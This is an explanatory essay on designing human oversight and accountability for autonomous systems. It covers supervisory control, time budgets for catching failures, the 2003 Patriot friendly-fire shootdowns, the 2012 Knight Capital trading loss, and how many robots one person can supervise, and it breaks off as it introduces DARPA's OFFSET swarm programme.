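# Human oversight of autonomous systems: how it is designed, when it catches failures, and what accountability requires

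## What human oversight and accountability mean

Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an autonomous system and intervene to reduce harm. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a commander, that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. An operation can have one without the other, though laws and company policies often mention them together, as if having a person at a screen provided both.

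An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a period without a person directing each one. Examples include a delivery robot that finds its own way along a pavement and a software agent that books freight overnight. An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. One definition of a drone in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* covers any land, sea or air vehicle under remote or automatic control, so a drone may have a pilot steering it continuously from a distant building. Many machines are partly autonomous. A survey drone, for example, may hold its height and avoid masts by itself but wait for a person to choose where it goes next. The person assigned to watch such a system is its overseer, whatever their job title.

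### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this kind of work decades before the term "human oversight" entered legislation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate distant undersea vehicles for tasks such as underwater search, with particular attention to "supervisory control" of semiautonomous vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff, and the manager becomes the supervisory controller.

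Their strict definition requires the computer to close a control loop, which means it reads its sensors, acts, reads them again and corrects itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. An undersea vehicle that keeps its depth by checking a pressure gauge qualifies. The broader definition also includes a computer that only converts raw data into a readable display, or a short command into many detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback. The two cases can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. So when something goes wrong, the supervisor may not know whether the vehicle is correcting for a current or carrying out a list of thruster commands without feedback.

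Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once. An intervention leads to new instructions after some delay, and lessons take much longer to reach the next plan. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since a person can see an alarm without knowing which of several faults caused it.

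Human oversight covers the middle of this cycle, from monitoring to intervention. Supervisory control is broader because the supervisor also has a task to finish. One person often does both jobs, and their wish to complete the mission then competes with their duty to halt it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act without their approval. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself but the person monitors it and can stop or correct it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The distinction is causal, because removing the person stops the system from producing decisions only if that person is in the loop.

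The difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto can be small in a design and still matter a great deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale of automation in 2000 in which, at one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next level, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. This is one step up in machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux treat it as a change of kind, because at the higher level a person who does nothing has let the action through.

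A single vehicle can combine these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for any person to correct. Someone may still have set the braking sensitivity beforehand, and Baum and Laux call this kind of influence anticipatory. They distinguish it from live monitoring and from periodic review, such as a weekly audit of logs, which can change only what the system does later.

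Describing a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" doesn't show whether they can intervene. An approver may get so many requests that they click through each one without thinking. Someone monitoring a system may have a stop button that doesn't work because the radio link is down, or two seconds to understand a situation that takes ten. Baum and Laux say that effective oversight typically requires the right position in the causal chain, but that this position isn't sufficient without ability, information and authority. They read European law the same way. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so under its wording a company could comply by having a person rubber-stamp each decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems, which a well-prepared person on the loop may provide better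 than an approver who barely checks each decision.

Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, because they consider an approver a component of the process who lacks distance from it. Their concern about distance is sound, but this definition is stricter than practice needs, since an approver who examines each action and can refuse it is exercising oversight. They also allow that one person can hold both roles.

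### What oversight is for

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

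The definition excludes some things that organisations like to count as oversight. "Deliberate" means that someone has designated and trained the overseer, so a passer-by who notices a drone drifting towards a road is useful but is not providing oversight. Because the definition judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, a staffed control room is not evidence of oversight by itself. The definition also allows for distributed oversight, in which an operator, an engineer and a compliance officer each do part of the job. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do damage, systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

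They also name three ways for oversight to reduce harm, in rising order of difficulty:

- *Handover.* The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This takes enough awareness of the situation to make the transfer safe.
- *Error detection.* The person recognises inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The system may give no warning at all, so success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether this particular person can spot it, and whether an effective remedy is at hand.
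- *Synergy.* The person corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

Synergy is the hardest because the overseer's own mistakes count against it. Someone who halts every doubtful drone flight will catch many errors but also stop many good flights, so they may do well at error detection while making the operation worse. A handover, by contrast, can begin with a request from the machine. A promise of "human oversight" commits an organisation to very little unless it specifies which of these it means, because each requires different staffing and tests.

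Whether a person can achieve any of them depends on causal power, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, it creates an illusion of control.

### Accountability as a relation

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wrote about European public institutions, not machines. He found that people used "accountability" as a term of praise for almost any kind of good government, and he narrowed it to a social relation whose presence an observer can check.

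Suppose a survey company's autonomous drone hits a crane. The company is the actor and the aviation regulator is the forum. The company is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the regulator, for instance why it approved a flight path so close to the crane. The regulator can question the company about its conduct and about gaps in the information it provides. It then passes judgement, which may be favourable, and the company may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, the relation is not accountability in Bovens's sense.

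Some scholars hold that accountability requires only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information. He still prefers the broader word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to formally punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward the actor. Someone other than the forum may impose the consequences. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives a later version with the same structure: explanation, debate with judgement, and consequences that may be positive or negative.

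In practice, accountability can involve more than one actor and one forum. An organisation may answer to elected politicians, courts, auditors, professional bodies and the public, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. In the problem of many hands, a forum cannot tell who inside an organisation contributed what. The forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person according to their contribution. Bovens finds individual accountability the most morally defensible basis for punishment, but it also takes the most work because the forum must first establish what each person contributed.

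### Neighbouring ideas

Responsibility is broader than accountability. It includes the duty to see that something goes well, which an overseer on watch has even if nobody asks about the shift, and it includes deserving blame afterwards. After an accident causes harm, a company can be accountable to a regulator and have to explain itself even when no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. Such a case is called a responsibility gap.

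Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to pay under the law. Courts are forums for accountability, so liability often emerges from an accountability process. But an insurer may pay for a damaged pier within a week without anyone having to explain why the vessel hit it. People can also be held accountable when they are not legally liable, as when a commander questions, judges and demotes an overseer who broke no law.

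Control means having power over something. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among many, since orders, budgets and regulations direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain anything. A person can control a drone with a stop button, but the drone cannot be held accountable, however autonomous it is, because the actors in Bovens's account are people and organisations. Publishing the drone's flight logs is not enough to create accountability, because openness helps a forum do its work but does not oblige anyone to scrutinise the logs.

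*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a Dagstuhl seminar working group that imagined one remote person responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a defined area. The person does not watch continuously. Vehicles refer critical situations to the person, who can choose a route, call in a task force or put a vehicle into a safe state, while the vehicles make the time-critical decisions. Two possible endings, which the group did not discuss, show that oversight and accountability can exist separately. In the first, the remote person misreads a request and sends a vehicle down a closed road. The company files no report, and no manager or regulator has any right to ask for an explanation, so the operation has oversight but no accountability for it. In the second, a vehicle brakes so hard that a passenger breaks a wrist. Nobody could have intervened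 in that moment, so there was no live oversight of the braking. The company is still held fully accountable, because a regulator summons it, asks why it chose those braking settings, finds the answer poor and suspends its permit.

### What "multi-domain" adds

Multi-domain autonomy means autonomous systems in two or more of land, air, sea, space and software, working in one operation. Usage varies. *Marinarium* (2026), which describes a robotics test facility, counts underwater and the water's surface as separate domains and leaves out software. In defence writing such as that of MCDC, a multinational military research programme, the domains include cyberspace, and a "multi-domain approach" extends to diplomatic and economic power, though these have little to do with overseeing machines.

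A person overseeing small drones, vessels and a planning program together has a different amount of time to respond to each. A small drone can reach an obstacle in seconds, a vessel takes longer, and the planning program can redirect every vehicle before anyone has read the screen.

Autonomous systems also differ in how much they depend on a communication link. *GURU* (2026) recounts a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and no satellite positioning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore overgeneralises when it describes every drone, ground robot and uncrewed surface vessel as dependent on a continuous link to an operator. Links are poor under water, and *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on robots that inspect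 ship hulls, treats limited data transmission as a long-standing obstacle to collaboration between people and machines. When the link is down, people can influence the system only through decisions they made beforehand.

More rules and organisations are involved as well. Aviation and maritime authorities typically license different people and investigate different accidents, and a planning program may fall under neither. Several organisations may each supply a part, so a forum has to work out which of them is responsible for a failure, and each organisation has to answer to several forums. The system can also fail without any single part appearing to fail. If a planning program sends a boat to the wrong place and the boat follows its instructions correctly, the boat's overseer sees nothing wrong with the boat.

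A hypothetical harbour search has all of these features on a small scale. A person is missing from a capsized boat, and the harbour authority sends out six aerial drones, two surface vessels and one underwater vehicle. A software planner divides the harbour into search areas and assigns them. The authority runs the two vessels, a contractor flies the drones, a survey firm operates the underwater vehicle, and a software company maintains the planner. The drones and vessels stay in radio contact. The underwater vehicle is out of contact for 40 minutes at a time, when nobody can see what it is doing or call it back. A bad assignment from the planner reaches the drones and vessels immediately, and the underwater vehicle the next time it makes contact.

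## Deciding which failures a person can catch, and where to place that person

Before an organisation assigns anyone to watch an autonomous system, it has to work out which failures that person could catch. Some failures cause harm before anyone can react, some produce no signal that reaches the person watching, and some look like normal operation.

### Listing the failures

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a way to list failures while a system is still being designed. The analyst draws the work of the person and the work of the machine as parallel lanes and marks every point where one passes something to the other. At each point the analyst asks how the exchange could go wrong, then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Six of the questions concern the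 machine's output. In the invented harbour search, they might turn up these failures:

- *Accuracy* (how often is the output acceptable?): a drone's camera software takes a buoy for a swimmer.
- *Bias* (do the bad outputs follow a pattern?): the software mostly misses swimmers in dark clothing.
- *Variability* (does the same input give the same output?): the planner divides the harbour differently each time it runs on identical data.
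- *Stability* (does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?): a vessel drifts one metre and the planner reassigns every drone.
- *Uncertainty* (does the system take account of confidence and report it?): the planner treats a doubtful sighting as a certain one.
- *Robustness* (does performance fall off gently near the edge of the conditions the designers had in mind?): in light fog the camera software stops finding anything, with no warning.

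The person may also not use the output as the designer intended. Larwood and colleagues distinguish use, misuse, abuse and disuse.

The paper's example is an imaginary assistant that recommends to air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The assistant's recommendation can change too often for the controller to keep up, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the assistant (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse). Even correct advice can therefore count as a failure if the controller cannot absorb it in time.

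The method covers only failures that arise because an autonomous system is present, and Larwood and colleagues say it does not replace ordinary safety engineering. The harbour authority would have to add jammed rudders, flat batteries and lost radio links to the list, along with failures that cross from one system to another, such as a bad assignment that a vessel carries out perfectly. For each entry, it should record the first visible sign, who could see it, and how much time passes between that sign and the harm.

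### The time test

A person can catch a failure during operation only if:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + transmission and effect < time to harm*

The time budget compares the time a person needs (the left side) with the time available (the right side), both measured from the first sign of the failure. Researchers who study drivers taking over from automated cars use "time budget" for the available time alone, but they make the same comparison. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, concludes that the available time should be longer than the driver's takeover time. It also notes that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

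Suppose an overseer in the invented harbour search needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 15 to understand it and 5 to decide what to do, and the command takes 2 seconds to arrive and take effect. The total is 32 seconds.

| Failure (invented) | Time to harm | Time a person needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones on a collision course | 8 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds too late |
| Vessel off course towards a pier | 240 seconds | 32 seconds | 208 seconds to spare |
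| Bad assignment from the planner | 120 seconds | 32 seconds | 88 seconds to spare |
| Any fault in the underwater vehicle while it is out of contact | Varies | Up to 40 minutes of silence, then 32 seconds | Nobody can reach it |

The two drones have to avoid each other by themselves, because training overseers won't prevent the collision. An overseer who was already watching both drones would need 22 seconds to respond. Even one who also understood the danger instantly would need 7 seconds, leaving one second before impact.

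The planner's row leaves less margin than it appears to. It allows 10 seconds for noticing, which assumes that something alerts the overseer, but no alarm goes off when a vessel correctly follows a bad assignment. Understanding, deciding and sending the command take 22 seconds, so the overseer has 98 seconds in which to notice. Someone who looks at the planner's screen every three minutes, and spots every bad assignment on it, will still be too late for almost half of them. The authority could have the planner display each new assignment and hold it until someone has looked. The authority should also use a slow overseer's times in the calculation, because some people take longer than the average, and some days are slower than others.

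The underwater vehicle fails the test because water limits communication with it. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, explain that water absorbs radio waves so strongly that radio is generally not feasible below the surface. Cables have a limited range, and acoustic signals arrive after a significant delay. In the harbour search, if a fault begins just after the vehicle submerges, no one learns of it for 40 minutes. A person can reliably catch only harm that takes longer than 40 minutes and 32 seconds to develop, such as a slow leak that would flood the hull in two hours. If a fault does its damage in ten minutes, a person can prevent the damage only if the fault begins in the last nine and a half of the 40 minutes without contact, a chance of roughly one in four.

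### Five positions for the person

The time test applies to a person who acts while the system is running. People can also act before it starts or after it finishes. There are five positions to choose from, and most operations need several.

Someone who sets limits beforehand decides where the system may go, for how long, with what equipment, and when it must stop. Limits work at machine speed and need no radio link. If software keeps a drone above 30 metres, the drone will not hit a 20-metre mast, whether or not anyone is watching. But a limit covers only hazards that somebody thought of, and a badly chosen limit causes the same error on every flight.

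A person who approves each action can stop any bad action the system proposes, if the action can wait and doing nothing in the meantime is safe. The approver cannot catch a fault in carrying out an approved action, or the absence of an action the system never proposed, such as a basin search that the planner left out. The approver also needs time and expertise, and a long run of requests can wear down even a capable one.

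A person who monitors a system and can veto its actions may notice a problem that no designer foresaw and the system has not recognised. This position is the most flexible but also the most fragile, because it needs a working link, enough time and continuous attention, and the system carries on if any of them is missing. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, consider monitoring a very poor use of human ability. They also show that if a ship automates two crew members' tasks and leaves one operator to look after both, that operator has become a monitor, even if the designers believed the tasks now ran by themselves.

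A person who only responds to the system's requests for help doesn't have to watch it continuously, but will catch only the problems that the system detects. A drone that calculates the wrong position with high confidence will not request help. Frizell and Weir accept planned handovers on the road, where a car can predict when it will leave its permitted area and can pull over if the driver isn't ready. They doubt that the same arrangement suits a warship, because battle damage comes without warning and the operator, who may not have been following events, must take over a situation too complex for the automation. The operator may also be out of practice, since the better the automation works, the less often anyone does the task by hand. Their argument rests on human-factors principles, not on a trial, and much of it depends on the warship having no safe way to wait. It applies less to a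 harbour vessel, which can stop its engines and hold position while its overseer assesses the problem.

Reviewing failures afterwards can prevent only repeats, such as the camera software again missing swimmers in dark clothing, and only if somebody has the authority to change the limits.

Failures that fit none of the live positions need automatic protection. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, one could stop the harbour planner from assigning two drones to the same height in the same area. A fallback state is a safe condition that the system enters without human help. A drone might hover and then land, a vessel might hold position, and an underwater vehicle might surface. Fallback states can also create hazards, since a surfacing vehicle may come up beneath a boat. The list of failures should include these hazards, as well as cases where interlocks and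 automatic defences act when they shouldn't.

### Patriot, 2003: about a minute

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system has two modes, which Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

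On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment for answering the query had a fault the crew did not know about.

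The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, almost twice the 32 seconds that the invented harbour overseer needs, so lack of time alone does not explain the failure. The crew had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one set of the codes used to recognise coalition aircraft. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

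Waiting was not safe either, because a real anti-radiation missile would have destroyed the crew's radar. When holding fire can also kill people, there is no obvious fallback, and the decision depends on the quality of the evidence. The criteria and rules that people had set beforehand were also poor. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the missile classification criteria as very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also found that the rules for engaging such missiles, which the crew had followed, were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that a US investigation found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

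Commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley recounts that units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order in effect approved a launch, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight.

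US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier review of the Army's work on the human side of the system, Hawley (2007) traces the problem to Patriot's design. Designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks the automation left for the operators, or to whether operators could reasonably perform them.

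Investigators disagreed more about the remedy than about the cause. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask for permission. In its summary report, *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, called for more operator involvement and control. It noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in front of the radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur. But Hawley also finds that people are very poor at the sustained watching that more operator control would require, and he accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm a crew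 approving each shot.

Choosing the person's position for each kind of target makes more sense than choosing one for the whole system. The Army's original guidance was similar. When it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode, after early studies had found that mode unsuitable against aircraft. Requiring the crew's approval works for a single ambiguous track among many friendly aircraft, if the crew has independent evidence to consult. Automatic fire is better against a salvo of ballistic missiles, when there is no time to ask for approval.

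### Knight Capital, 2012: about 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had far more time than the Patriot crew and still could not work out what was wrong. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) describes how, in late July 2012, Knight installed new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

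When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the old function no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

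From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the order program and carried the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account to which Knight had assigned a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display that limit, raised no automatic alert and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. The program kept trading while they searched. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly,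 which activated Power Peg on those as well.

On the time test, Knight's staff needed minutes to notice the failure and longer than the whole event to understand it. More time would only have let the losses grow. A way to act without understanding the cause could have helped. Staff could see that the firm was buying and selling far too much without knowing about Power Peg, and disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the losses whatever their cause. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this, and the SEC concluded that it needed one. An overseer who can safely stop a system, not just repair it, can leave most of the diagnosis until afterwards.

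Automatic limits would have been quicker still. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit that blocked further orders. Both checks are simple arithmetic and require no judgement. Knight had also had a chance to find such weaknesses when it reviewed an earlier error. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

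### Comparing the domains

The table below gives one typical failure for each domain. The times marked "invented" come from the harbour search.

| Domain | Example failure and time available | What a person can catch live | What to set beforehand or make automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | A car meets a situation that it cannot handle; often seconds | A planned handover with enough warning | Emergency braking; a stop at the roadside if nobody takes over |
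| Air | Two drones converge; 8 seconds (invented) | Slow drift out of the assigned area; a battery running low | Collision avoidance; hovering, then landing |
| Sea surface | A vessel goes off course; 240 seconds (invented) | Most course errors, while the link holds | Holding position when the link fails; avoidance at close range |
| Underwater | Any fault during a 40-minute silence (invented) | Only harm that develops more slowly than the silence lasts | Limits on depth, area and duration; surfacing after a fault |
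| Weapons | Patriot classifies an aircraft as a missile; about a minute | A doubtful classification, given independent evidence | Narrow target criteria; automatic fire only against threats too fast for approval |
| Trading | Knight's program repeats orders; about 45 minutes, with losses from the start | Abnormal positions, given authority to disconnect | Comparison of orders in and out; capital limits that block orders |
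| Software agents | The planner issues a bad assignment; 120 seconds (invented) | An assignment that looks wrong before vehicles act on it | Limits on what the agent may change; a hold on changes that affect many vehicles |

Whether a person can catch a failure depends more on how fast it happens than on the domain. A car approaching the edge of its permitted area can warn its driver well in advance, but if a child steps out in front of the same car, it has to brake by itself. In trading, individual orders go out faster than anyone can read them, but their results may build up in an account slowly enough for a person to notice.

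Distance can also increase the time a person needs. When robotaxis call on remote staff, communication delay adds to that time. Albrecht and colleagues note that low bandwidth limits what an autonomous ship can send ashore. An experienced crew on board also responds to odd noises, vibration and the way the ship moves, and current sensors can't measure all of these. A person ashore may therefore notice a failing engine later than someone on board would, so estimates of how long noticing takes should come from trials at the remote desk.

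### Control beforehand or control during operation

When a person cannot intervene during operation, as with the underwater vehicle, people disagree about whether anyone controls the system. Much of the disagreement is about "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners introduced in the debate on autonomous weapons. Albrecht and colleagues hold that such control requires a person to be involved in every ethically important decision the system makes, closely enough to be genuinely responsible for the consequences. Approving each action meets this requirement best, and monitoring may be enough in less sensitive settings. Deciding only when and how to use a system does not count, because nobody controls its individual decisions once it is operating.

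Wood (2026), a philosopher writing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can have meaningful control over a system through the rules they set beforehand, rather than at the moment the system applies them. In Wood's view, requiring a person to direct each attack would rule out anti-missile defences that have to act without waiting for anyone. It would also count against older weapons that scatter their charges over an area, because the person who fires them cannot foresee the conditions at each point of impact.

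Deployers can narrow what may happen by limiting the system's range and equipment, having it switch itself off after an hour, restricting where and when it is used, and specifying what its sensors must detect before it acts. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night when farmers are not out on their machines. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the commander was still in control, much as a soldier who throws a grenade controls it without controlling every fragment.

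The argument holds only if the deployer knows the system well enough to foresee what it will do and acts in good faith. Wood excludes systems that keep learning in the field, and expects more extensive precautions as the time and distance between release and effect increase. He also argues that a person who approves a machine's recommendations out of deference may have less control than one who sets careful limits and lets the machine act on its own within them.

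In the harbour search, the survey firm sends the underwater vehicle into a marked area with a maximum depth, a 40-minute timer and an instruction to surface if it touches anything. The firm has drawn the area to avoid a mooring cable that runs through the harbour. These limits do everything a live overseer could have done, without needing a link to the vehicle. Wood's account fits this case well, and insisting on live control would prevent the firm from using the vehicle without making the search any safer.

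Now suppose that ten minutes into the silence a rescue diver enters the marked area from a boat. The limits were reasonable when the firm set them, but nobody can send the vehicle new instructions. Wood could reply that the firm remains in control and responsible because it knew something like this might happen and accepted the risk. That is a plausible answer about responsibility, but limits set beforehand can preserve someone's responsibility for a failure without giving anyone a chance to catch it. The Tornado case is similar. People had set the criteria and the rules, which may satisfy Wood's idea of control, but the aircraft was still shot down.

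Albrecht and colleagues are right that nobody controls the vehicle's individual decisions during the silence, but that doesn't mean the firm must keep it ashore. They allow that other safeguards can take over where the use raises no special ethical concern and the risk is demonstrably low, and they cite European guidelines that call for more testing and stricter governance as oversight decreases. They and Wood could well permit the same dive to survey an empty harbour. With people in the water, the firm would have a much harder time showing that the risk is low.

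Wood wants each deployment linked to a distinct human decision, but in the harbour search the planner sends the vehicle a new search area whenever the vehicle makes contact. If the vehicle accepts the area and submerges again by itself, no person has decided on that dive. The survey firm can fix this by having the vehicle wait at the surface until someone has compared the new area with what is in the water at that moment. Waiting there is safe enough in most conditions, so approval only makes the search a little longer. Shorter dives would also help, since a vehicle that surfaces every ten minutes has information that is at most ten minutes old. Divers should stay out of the vehicle's area until it is back at the surface.

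## Setting how many systems one person supervises

An overseer who needs 32 seconds to stop a failure must be free when it begins. If one person supervises several systems, a failure in one may continue while they deal with another. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of systems one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, which can be estimated simply.

### Calculating fan-out

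Estimating how many robots one person can supervise requires three measures of time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, define *neglect time* as the average time an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a threshold. *Interaction time* is how long the operator takes to understand the robot's situation, decide what to tell it and enter the instruction. *Waiting time* is the time lost to delays, for example while the operator works out which robot needs help or waits for its video to load.

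Suppose a person has just finished with one robot. They can leave it alone for its neglect time and deal with other robots in the meantime, each of which takes up an interaction plus a wait. Dividing gives the number of other robots they can fit in, and adding one counts the robot they started with:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

In the invented harbour search, a drone can search alone for 60 seconds before it starts to miss patches of water. Each check takes 15 seconds, plus 5 seconds of waiting. The fan-out is 60 / (15 + 5) + 1 = 4, so one person cannot supervise all six drones. If they tried, a full round would take 120 seconds and each drone would go 100 seconds without attention. To raise the fan-out to six, the contractor would have to build drones that can search alone for 100 seconds, or cut each check, including the wait, from 20 seconds to 12.

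Another way to calculate the limit is to add up the share of the person's time each system takes. A drone takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or 25%, so four drones take all of it. This method also works for a mixture of systems. If a vessel can go 180 seconds alone and then needs 20 seconds of attention, it takes 10%. Six drones and two vessels therefore need 170% of one person's time, not counting time spent looking at the planner.

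### Where the formula breaks down

A person working at their calculated fan-out has no spare time. The overseer with four drones moves from one to the next without a pause, so anything unexpected makes them late for the next drone and the one after that. The 60 seconds is only an average, so some drones will need attention sooner.

Waiting time also varies. Crandall and Cummings distinguish waits during an interaction, waits in a queue, and waits because the operator has lost track of a robot. With more robots, queues get longer and it becomes easier to lose track. The formula uses waiting time to calculate the number of robots, but waiting time itself partly depends on that number. If the harbour authority measured waiting time in a trial with two drones, the result would probably be too short for four.

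Crandall and Cummings also assume identical robots doing independent tasks. The harbour drones are identical, but one planner assigns all their tasks. Suppose a bad assignment reaches all six drones and will cause harm in 120 seconds. An overseer who notices after 10 seconds and spends 20 seconds on each drone will finish at 130 seconds, which is too late for the last one. Two overseers with three drones each would finish at 70 seconds. A single command that makes every drone hover would be better, because it takes the same time for any number of drones.

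The biggest limitation is the definition of acceptable performance. Crandall and Cummings had people direct simulated robots through a maze for eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. The display alerted participants when a robot had reached its goal or an object, or was carrying an object without orders to leave. If no warning appeared, the software had classified the robot's progress as satisfactory. This is a reasonable way to measure how many robots a person can keep busy, but it doesn't test how many a person can check for faults the software has missed, which is likely to be a lower number.

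### OFFSET: one commander and about a hundred robots

One person has directed far more than four machines in the field. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities, particularly its final exercise at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021.

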